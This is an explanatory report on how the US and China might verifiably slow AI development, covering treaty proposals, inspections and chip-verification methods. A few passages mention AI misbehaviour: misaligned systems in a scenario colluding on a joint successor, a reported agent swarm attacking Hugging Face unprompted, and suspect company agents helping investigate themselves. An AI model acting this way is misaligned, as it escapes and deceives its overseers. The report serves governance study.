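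In the other ending, the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a full treaty in 2031. Companies need a licence to build advanced AI and may not exceed a capability limit, which the signatories review every year and can raise by a supermajority. Licensed companies pay a fee and a 25 per cent tax, and the signatories divide the money according to population and development needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects sites and audits companies.

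The treaty comes after researchers have learned to detect deception in AI systems and then found a reliable way to prevent it. By then a government gives up much less by slowing down, because it no longer has to choose between safety and keeping up. Özcan and colleagues don't explain the hardest part of enforcement, which is how the IAEA would find an undeclared data centre and what would happen if America or China broke the rules.

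In "Arms Race", China proposes a pause on military AI in July 2028 and links it to Taiwan. The United States refuses because it cannot reliably verify a pause. China invades Taiwan in one ending, while in the other it blockades the island and threatens nuclear action unless the United States halts its secret AI projects. The United States then agrees to pause some military AI programmes if China does too. China also drops key tariffs and guarantees supplies of critical minerals, and the United States promises no further export restrictions on AI hardware and no attacks on Chinese infrastructure. "Arms Race" does not say whether China lifts the blockade.

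Between the refusal and the truce, the consequences of refusing a pause get worse, but the methods for verifying one don't improve. After the truce, the EU and neutral countries station auditors in the main data centres and chip factories, supported by satellite images and tamper-evident cameras. Both sides still suspect hidden sites. The auditors also can't tell ordinary use of a model from covert training, so governments restrict commercial AI severely and markets crash. Everyone hopes to hold out for two more years, until chips that record and limit training can replace the existing ones.

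Another scenario, "Take-off", has an ending in which misaligned AI systems negotiate for months and then build a joint successor to serve a weighted compromise between their goals. The successor resembles Consensus-1, but no government signs an agreement.

None of the five narratives in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a US–China settlement. The closest is "Augmented Growth", in which allies, including the EU and the English-speaking Five Eyes countries, agree on safety standards for the most capable systems after some dangerous incidents. Compliance with the wider international rules is partial, and governments struggle to confirm who is cheating. The report's "Take-Off" narrative, which is separate from the think tank's story, has an arms race as tense as the Cold War.

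The British scenarios are tools for testing policy and have no probabilities attached, but their scale for international cooperation is meant to cover the plausible outcomes for 2030. At the top of the scale, countries share standards but still compete strategically and build military AI. By that measure, an end to the race by 2030 would be more cooperation than the British government planned for.

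### Offers from the side that is ahead

Two well-known essays from 2024 proposed winning the race first and making a deal afterwards. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should offer China terms once it was clear that the United States would win. China would give up its superintelligence project and accept safety rules. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

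Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure a lead in AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries, and use that lead to gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy, until even its adversaries were better off accepting. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953.

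Under Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The IAEA followed in 1957. But the programme did not end the race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons. The American arsenal grew from fewer than 1,500 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Atoms for Peace was mainly an offer to countries without the bomb, whereas China already has an advanced AI industry.

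The programme also shows why a generous offer is hard to design. A reactor is a convincing gift because the giver can't easily take it back, but for the same reason the giver can't control how it is used. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The country leading in AI would face the same trade-off. If it lets other countries use its models over the internet, it can cut them off at any time, which makes the offer safe for the leader but hard for the others to rely on. If it hands over weights or chips, the recipients can rely on them but can also use them to start racing again.

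Under Forethought's proposal, countries that stop training frontier models (the most advanced ones) would get cheap but restricted access to AI, trade in AI products, a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty, and some equity in the project. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade.

The equity is probably too small to persuade China. In the earlier example from Fearon, the declining state attacked because fighting was worth 4.5 to it and the best peace only 1.45. Suppose that the leader could also give it a share x of the prize in every later period, and could never take it back. Peace would then be worth

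1 + 0.9x/(1 − 0.9) = 1 + 9x

which reaches 4.5 when x is about 0.39. The numbers are illustrative, and a costlier war would lower the share needed. Forethought sets aside 10 per cent of the equity for all the countries that comply, half of it in equal parts and half by population. If nearly every country complied, China would get about 1 per cent. The other benefits may be worth far more, but the leader could withdraw them.

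A Chinese official would have a more basic doubt about whether the United States would keep its promises, which is the commitment problem again. Amodei's version is especially hard for Beijing to accept, since China would have to support a campaign to promote democracy. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference suits Beijing better, but in AI 2027's slowdown ending, China signs a peace treaty and its government still falls.

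Aschenbrenner answers that a losing China would have no better option. That might explain why China would sign, but not why it would believe the promise or wait quietly while the American lead grew. Its motive for preventive war would be strongest before the lead became decisive, and his offer would come only after that. Plan A addresses these problems better by making the offer earlier and placing new American data centres within China's reach.

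By September 2026 Amodei was putting more emphasis on slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. If American companies slowed down, Washington would have a smaller lead to bargain with, but Beijing would have less reason to act before an offer came.

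## Published proposals for a halt or an audited slowdown

The published proposals closest to the scenarios' treaties range from a complete halt to a modest slowdown. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published in November 2025. It includes the full text of a treaty and proposes a halt that could last for decades. MIRI's team thinks that AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify stopping.

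### A cap on training

The United States and China lead the coalition and are at first the only members of its Executive Council. The council decides by consensus, and either country can veto proposals from the Coalition Technical Body, the inspecting agency. In an emergency the agency's director can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If the council deadlocks, the existing limits stay in force, which favours the halt, whereas Plan A in *AI 2040* left it unclear how the two governments would settle disputes about the rules. The council also approves challenge inspections, or visits to suspected sites. Requiring unanimity for these would be a bad rule, because a member under suspicion could block the inspection.

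The limits apply to the number of operations used in training, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors see the code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing | A week to two years |
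| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | More than ten weeks |

The cap is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them much further.

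Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to register these clusters by location, type and serial number, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Inspectors would monitor how the registered chips are used, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

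The two limits fit together. In FP8, a low-precision number format, an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them, busy half the time, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, so reaching the cap takes

10²⁴ / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or two years. In the more precise FP16 format the chips are half as fast and need four. An unregistered cluster of the largest permitted size is therefore a poor way to break the treaty.

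A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the cap in 12 days, and in a year it could do about eight times the training that DeepSeek-R1 needed. MIRI's team thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, is unsure about 1,000, and expects anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The cap would restrain companies, which mostly obey the law, much better than a government that had decided to cheat.

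The draft also covers countries that stay out. MIRI's team estimates that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the US and China paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Members therefore may not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-members without special permission. If a country outside the treaty works towards superintelligence anyway, members can impose sanctions and then disrupt the work. The main inducement to sign is that members may keep and use their chips under supervision. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does with nuclear inspectors.

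### Forbidding research

MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. MIRI calls research bans controversial and normally a bad idea, but doesn't see how the cap could last without one. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, if sixteen chips need two years to train a model of a certain ability today, they would need eight months a year from now and nine days in four years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold by itself.

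The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it across many small, scattered clusters, and improved AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains allowed. Members may not fund, teach or publish anything in the restricted areas. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. They would also examine training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which may use only approved techniques. An unfamiliar method in one of those runs would be evidence of banned research.

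Restrictions on research may be hard to enforce, because research needs no conspicuous factory and a good idea can fit in an email. MIRI responds that few people are capable of the work. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and millions more have a basic knowledge of the field.

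The size of a secret project matters a lot here. Suppose that each participant has a 1 per cent chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. A project with 100 people stays secret for three years with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

while one with ten people has a 74 per cent chance. If a government frightens its researchers enough to lower the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent each, the larger project also has a 74 per cent chance. So the ban would probably break up the large, open research community, but it would be much less reliable against a small group or a well-guarded state laboratory. It might still be worth having. A few dozen people with few chips to test their ideas on would be unlikely to keep up the threefold yearly improvement, and slower improvement would keep the cap useful for longer.

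The legal precedents are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the doctrine violates free speech. The United States also controlled the export of encryption as a weapon until 1996, but strong encryption spread around the world anyway. MIRI's team says precedents show that a measure can be adopted but don't show that it will work.

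Critics may also fear what a government would do with a list of researchers and the power to question them. The draft argues that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That will persuade readers who already expect superintelligence soon, but others would have to accept a definite loss of freedom to avoid a danger they think is remote.

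The August 2025 draft assumed that it was fairly safe to let people use existing models, because they did not obviously seem able to do much AI research. It warned that if this changed, inspectors would have to control what models are used for as well as how they are trained, which would be more intrusive. The assumption about research ability already looked dated by September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI systems across the industry had started to help build their successors. A treaty signed now would need a way to see what companies ask their models to do.

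### Inspectors inside the companies

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), both of the Center for AI Safety, propose checking compliance by sending people into data centres. They are responding to sceptics who say that a deal with China must wait for better technology, because neither country would accept monitoring that exposed its secrets, and devices that can check a chip without exposing secrets are not yet secure. A determined government might, for instance, extract a chip's cryptographic keys or alter its memory with a laser.

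Under "whole-lab inspection", the US and China would each have inspectors working inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres and question staff. They could read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of what its chips are doing. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and save the logs of their experiments, which means much of the equipment is in place.

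This would allow more precise rules than a cap on FLOP. Inspectors could pick out the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they were research on making AI more capable. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or forbid agents from starting training runs. They could let a company train its model further on medicine or safety but not on general skills such as using a computer.

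Foreign inspectors would be less likely to catch work done away from the sites they monitor. A government that meant to cheat would send some good researchers to a military site with undeclared chips. The departure of well-known staff might give this away, but otherwise Choussat and Khoja rely on chipmakers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity use to detect it. This is much the same search as in *AI 2040*, and it depends just as much on honest Chinese records.

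Inspectors would also have far too much to read. Choussat and Khoja suggest that they direct AI agents to search the files, using either the company's own agents or outside ones they trust. Using the company's agents is risky because the system under suspicion would be helping with the investigation, the same problem that made China's tests of DeepCent-2 worthless in *AI 2027*. Using outside agents means letting a rival's AI read everything in the company.

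Coe and Vaynman's security requirement is the harder one for this plan to meet. Each country would have to reveal its companies' algorithms and research plans, and probably the weak points in their computer security and some of their work for the government. Choussat and Khoja do not list model weights, but a rival with enough chips could learn a lot from the code and logs about how to build a similar model.

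They reply that these secrets leak already. Employees move between companies, insiders can be bribed, and a determined state can probably hack its way in. This is a good argument about training methods but a weaker one about military work, which the plan doesn't say how to shield. MIRI's draft permits lighter, more automated checks at sensitive sites, but those sites would then be the obvious places to cheat.

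The exchange would also be unequal. American companies are ahead, so Chinese inspectors would learn more from them than American inspectors would learn in China. That might make the offer attractive to Beijing and very hard to defend in Washington. If either country refused, Choussat and Khoja say the other could still slow it down with export controls, sabotage of its suppliers or cyberattacks on its training runs. This fallback is the standoff described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose co-author Dan Hendrycks suggested the idea of whole-lab inspection.

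Their argument does establish that governments could begin monitoring the declared companies quickly, but not that they want to. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. There is therefore some public support for going slower, but people who want slower progress may not accept Chinese inspectors in the United States.

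### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked Washington to support international work on technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. By early August, the letter had 1,324 signatures. Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

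That is a request for preparation, and the blogger thezvi, who endorses it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that it does not call for anyone to slow down now. The signatories' problem is partly the same as the two countries'. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that think a slowdown may be needed but can't risk slowing down alone. A law could solve that problem among American companies but not between the United States and China. The letter's central request does not specify what either country would have to give up.

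According to Fortune (2026), the letter also says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace. Choussat and Khoja quote the letter approvingly but disagree on this point, because they think inspectors with office passes are enough to start with. MIRI's team takes a middle position, since it thinks chips that outsiders can securely monitor from a distance are two to five years away and would use inspectors until then.

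Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded more sceptically. They accept that AI research is on its way to being automated, but are less sure how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues write that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly. They propose that governments define danger thresholds in advance. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

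Fist and Khan would still fund verification technology now, so they are not far from the signatories on what the letter requests. They differ much more from MIRI. A ban on broad areas of research, run by a new international agency, would probably fail Fist and Khan's tests that a policy should target only serious and irreversible harms and should not create an apparatus likely to be misused.

### Amodei's three steps

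Amodei's September essay went further than the letter by saying that companies should slow down. He gives two reasons. AI is speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without anyone having told them to. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He wants an extra year or two for safety work before models reach critical levels of ability, and proposes three steps:

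1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law may stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and verifiable.

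Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would see much of what Choussat and Khoja's inspectors would, but they would work for independent organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, rather than for a rival government. Their reports could reassure Americans about Anthropic, but a Chinese official would have little reason to rely on them unless China had a say in choosing the evaluators.

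Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, so a slowdown on its terms might suit it. Amodei does ask governments to make the first step compulsory. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would require outside testing and embedded evaluators and set speed limits on self-improving AI. This answers part of Karpf's objection, although the head of a company the law would regulate is still drafting the rules.

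Part 2 also rejects a halt like MIRI's. Amodei says stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. The first reason has little force against MIRI's draft unless inspections fail, since the draft would stop China too. The main disagreement is over whether companies can build AI safely. Decades of restricted research would be very wasteful if a year or two of extra safety work is enough, but if it isn't, pacing would only delay the disaster slightly.

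Even if he is right about safety, his plan has a timing problem. He wants to gain one or two years without giving up the American lead, but MIRI's team put that lead at about six months in 2025, and a critic of *AI 2040* put it at eight. With a lead that short, China would pass the American companies if they delayed by a year and it continued at its present speed. The first two steps can therefore supply the time he wants only if the lead is much longer than those estimates, or if something slows China as well.

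Amodei would slow China partly without its consent. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he favours limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). In May, Anthropic had already argued that democracies must lead in AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, a prospect that is a motive for preventive war in Fearon's model.

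*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter by Falcucci to the Straits Times, argues that calling China a "grave danger" makes talks less likely and that the two countries should start from what both stand to lose. The terms of a deal would probably matter more than the tone. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one.

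Fist and Khan similarly want a longer American lead as leverage in negotiations. But leverage is useful only if the country that has it is willing to give something up. When Amodei restated his third step in November, he called for both coordinating with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls". His plan rules out relaxing those controls, which is one of the most valuable things Washington could offer in return for Chinese restraint.

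## What inspectors could learn from chips and data centres

Any audited slowdown depends on inspectors being able to find out what a rival's chips are doing without learning everything else about its AI. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the scheme from which much of the later work descends. It has three parts:

1. Firmware, the software built into a chip, occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
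2. The company keeps enough records of each training run to prove how it arrived at those weights.
3. Inspectors monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked ones.

The scheme leaves consumer devices alone and is meant to keep companies' models and data confidential. It is more a research plan than a finished system, and it breaks the problem into narrower technical problems.

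Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' task into four questions:

- Did the company produce its declared models and their outputs in the way it says?
- Do those models, data and code have the properties that the rules require?
- Are the chips in known data centres also doing unreported work?
- Does anyone have hidden data centres?

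Someone who cheats will do it wherever inspection is weakest, so good answers to three of these questions don't make up for a bad answer to the fourth. Baker and colleagues consider only work that would occupy thousands of chips for several months. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

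Several mediocre layers of inspection can together work well. If three independent layers each had a 45 per cent chance of exposing a covert project, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.55³, or 83 per cent. That detection rate deterred cheating in the earlier example where the prize, G, was 200. But real layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because a government that can falsify a data centre's records can probably also intimidate the staff there.

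*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check several kinds of AI agreement. It makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions to keep its conclusions robust. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the team works, describes the ideal as a scheme that shows one party that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. These two goals are the same as Coe and Vaynman's transparency and security requirements, and they explain why so many of the techniques rely on codes, seals and samples.

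### Counting and registering chips

To start a register, the owner declares each chip's serial number and site. Inspectors then visit the site and compare the numbers to check that the declared chips are there, but the owner could have replaced them with fakes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to smuggle servers to China and used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

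Anyone can copy a sticker, so inspectors should also have the chip switched on and check its identity electronically. Modern AI chips support this through attestation, in which the chip answers a challenge using a secret key unique to it. The key is much harder to copy than a sticker, though a well-equipped state might manage it.

Visits to data centres are expensive, so inspectors could watch live video instead. A cheater could send them AI-generated video of a compliant data centre, but inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected on camera and by placing each camera in view of another.

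Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them in. This would not disrupt a data centre much, since chips fail anyway. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips that they cite, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. If 1 per cent of the registered chips have gone missing, the chance that a request for n chips includes at least one of them is

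1 − 0.99ⁿ

and 300 requests give a 95 per cent chance of discovery. This is true whether the register lists a hundred thousand chips or ten million. The proposal is for American export controls, with American embassies as the collection points, so a treaty would need somewhere that both countries trust. Sampling also can't reveal a chip that nobody registered in the first place.

### Confirming location by signal delay

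A chip that is running can be checked much more often. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers with its secret key. The server measures the time t between sending the challenge and receiving the answer. If the signal travels at speed v, the chip's distance d from the landmark is limited by

d ≤ vt/2

If a chip responds to a server at a known location within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of that server, because light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in mainland China.

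A slow reply reveals much less about location than a fast one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that delays come from indirect routes and network congestion as well as distance. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down the position, and satellite links might supplement measurements made over the internet.

Export officials mostly want to know which country a chip is in, but treaty inspectors would want to know which building it is in. To show that a chip is within 10 km of a landmark, a signal must make the round trip between them over fibre in no more than a tenth of a millisecond. The landmark would therefore have to be inside the data centre or close to it, where the host could reach the inspectors' equipment.

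Avellar and Grunewald name several weaknesses in the method. A cheater might make a chip appear to be somewhere else by using a faster connection than the inspectors assumed, or might take control of a landmark. A stolen key would let another device respond in the chip's place. The method also works only when the chip is switched on and connected, so it can't track one in a warehouse or on a ship. But it is cheap. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

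### Tamper-evident housings

AI 2027's appendix on verification considers four methods: intelligence agencies, switching the chips off, hardware-enabled mechanisms and AI-powered lie detectors. Switching the chips off is the most reliable but extremely costly. The scenario's AI systems are confident that hardware-enabled mechanisms could work, and have in mind something like a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" (FlexHEG).

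A FlexHEG encloses an AI chip and a secure processor in a sealed box. The processor checks the chip's work against the agreed rules. Inspectors examine the box for signs of tampering, and if they find none, they have reason to believe the processor's reports without seeing the model.

Someone could defeat the box by opening it without leaving a trace or by hiding a weakness in the processor at the factory. In AI 2027, both countries would therefore have to design the mechanism together, supervise its installation and admit inspectors regularly. These measures don't fully rule out tampering at the factory. Baker and colleagues list scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design as an unsolved problem.

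### Limits on the links between chips

Training a large model on many groups of chips requires the groups to keep exchanging results, whereas a model in ordinary use can send out little more than text. Inspectors can therefore limit the cables between groups to hinder this kind of training while still allowing ordinary use.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, and the groups must exchange a full set of changes after each of 100,000 updates. Over a link that carries one gigabit a second, each exchange takes 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours, so the whole run would take about 50 years. Inspectors who know only how the cables run and how much they can carry can therefore tell that the groups can't train a large model together in the usual way.

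A hidden cable or better algorithms would defeat the limit. If the groups could exchange results once every 500 updates instead, the exchanges would take only 37 days in total. This would work only if each group were large enough to train its own copy of the model, so inspectors could respond by making the groups smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect limits on computing to become harder to maintain because of training methods that need little communication.

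Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts it according to the results, is another problem for inspectors. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which look a lot like ordinary use of the model.

### Re-running samples of a training run

Inspectors can check a training run directly by repeating parts of it. The company declares the starting weights, the data and the code, and saves the weights at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments. Inspectors choose some segments at random, load the weights saved at the start of each, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the weights saved at the end. If they match, the company probably trained the model as it declared.

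The amount of computing inspectors need depends on how small a violation they want to catch. If a company has falsified 100 of 1,000 segments, re-running 29 of them gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, for 2.9 per cent of the original computing. If it has falsified only ten, the inspectors have to re-run about 260 for the same chance, using more than a quarter of the original computing. Baker and colleagues therefore think inspectors could check a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it.

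The inspectors need the company's weights, data and code for this, but no company would let a rival's government take them away. Baker and colleagues propose running the calculation on small computing clusters that both parties guard, so the inspectors would leave with only the result.

Different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat can try to exploit. A cheat might also design data or code to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list how to detect this among the unsolved research problems.

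Even an accurate record of the declared jobs doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors could estimate a data centre's total work from its power use and compare it with those jobs. If they could do this to within 3 per cent at a site with 100,000 H100s, the company could still use the equivalent of 3,000 chips for secret work, which could reach the MIRI draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days. The same error would matter much less under an agreement that only keeps two large rivals at a similar pace, because 3 per cent of a company's chips would not put it far ahead.

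Inspectors could check more precisely by recording the traffic itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would capture everything entering and leaving a cluster, in a way that both parties could trust. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from data that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. A company that had recorded fingerprints of its traffic could not later substitute a harmless version of the work, because the numbers would no longer match. It could still cheat if it found a way to send data around the device.

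### Searching for undeclared chips

All of these checks depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the effort goes into watching known chips. Two of the eight include no method for finding hidden ones.

Inspectors would start with the supply chain because a few companies dominate it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips require. Three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could use these companies' records to work out how many chips exist, then subtract the declared ones to find the most that anyone could be hiding.

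Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and can already use public information to trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million, or roughly 5 per cent of the total. In Plan A, investigators fail to find 1.5 per cent. That lower figure is plausible, since governments could demand records that Epoch AI can't see.

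But an owner's name does not reveal where the chips are. Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large data centres. Sales records are least useful when someone is trying to hide chips. Grunewald said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country through a shell company or distributor, relabel them and send them on to China. The shell company then disappears. He said shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

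A hidden data centre also uses electricity and gives off heat, but the signs become ordinary as the building gets smaller:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | Cooling equipment | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres | Usually, if nobody has disguised it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | With difficulty |
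| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a 12-metre container | No |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, image-recognition software identified every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed every smaller one. They conclude that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They also can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government disguises the site.

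Electricity records can also help inspectors identify large sites, if the power company cooperates. Like data centres, many cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw a steady load day and night, so inspectors would need to visit a suspicious site to confirm what it is. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single study of public information, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better.

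People are the remaining source of evidence. Baker and colleagues say that governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation, but a small, loyal team might still keep its work secret. Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission, but their findings are hard to prove to anyone else. AI 2027 suggests that advanced AI might make lie detectors reliable enough for governments to use when questioning each other's officials, but that politicians would probably resist because they could no longer lie themselves.

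### How better algorithms help a covert project

Searches also become less effective with time. At the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that MIRI's team estimates, a covert project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 33,000 in a year and 11,000 in two years. The number of years until it needs only 10,000 is

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1

If a ban on research reduced the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.7, a tenfold improvement would take about 4.3 years. Better chips also make data centres harder to detect, because satellites look for heat and newer chips do more calculations for the same power. A building with the computing power of 10,000 H100s may eventually resemble the one in the middle row of the table.

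Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, inspectors only have to find the chips that already existed when the agreement began. An early agreement would therefore leave them with fewer chips to find and more time before a small cluster became dangerous.

AI 2027 treats small hidden clusters as less of a threat, at least while the declared chips keep running. It expects both countries to have some, but argues that these clusters could not keep up with the much larger monitored data centres. If the declared chips are off, a hidden cluster with 5 per cent of the earlier computing power can still do research about 5 per cent as fast as before. That is tolerable for a while, but the hidden research eventually favours whichever country is better at smuggling and spying. Like Plan A's estimate, the argument assumes that nobody finds an exceptionally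 good algorithm.

### Replacing most of the world's chips

Existing chips may not be secure enough for a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, so governments might need new chips. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the two countries replace nearly all their chips within "several months". The new chips are a "significant minority" of the total by October 2028, two months after factories start converting to make them.

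A simple calculation shows how fast that is. Measure the world's stock in computing power, and suppose that it doubles every D months, that every new chip complies with the treaty and that the old chips keep running. After t months, the share that complies is

1 − 2^(−t/D)

With yearly doubling, the new chips make up half of the total after 12 months and two-thirds after about 19.

| Time for the stock to double | Share after 2 months | Share after 6 months | Time to reach half | Time to reach two-thirds |
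|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 21% | 50% | 6 months | 9.5 months |
| 9 months | 14% | 37% | 9 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 11% | 29% | 12 months | 19 months |
| 24 months | 6% | 16% | 24 months | 38 months |

For the new chips to make up two-thirds of the stock in six months, the stock would have to double every 3.8 months. Designing the new chip and converting the factories adds to the time needed if the factories keep making old chips meanwhile.

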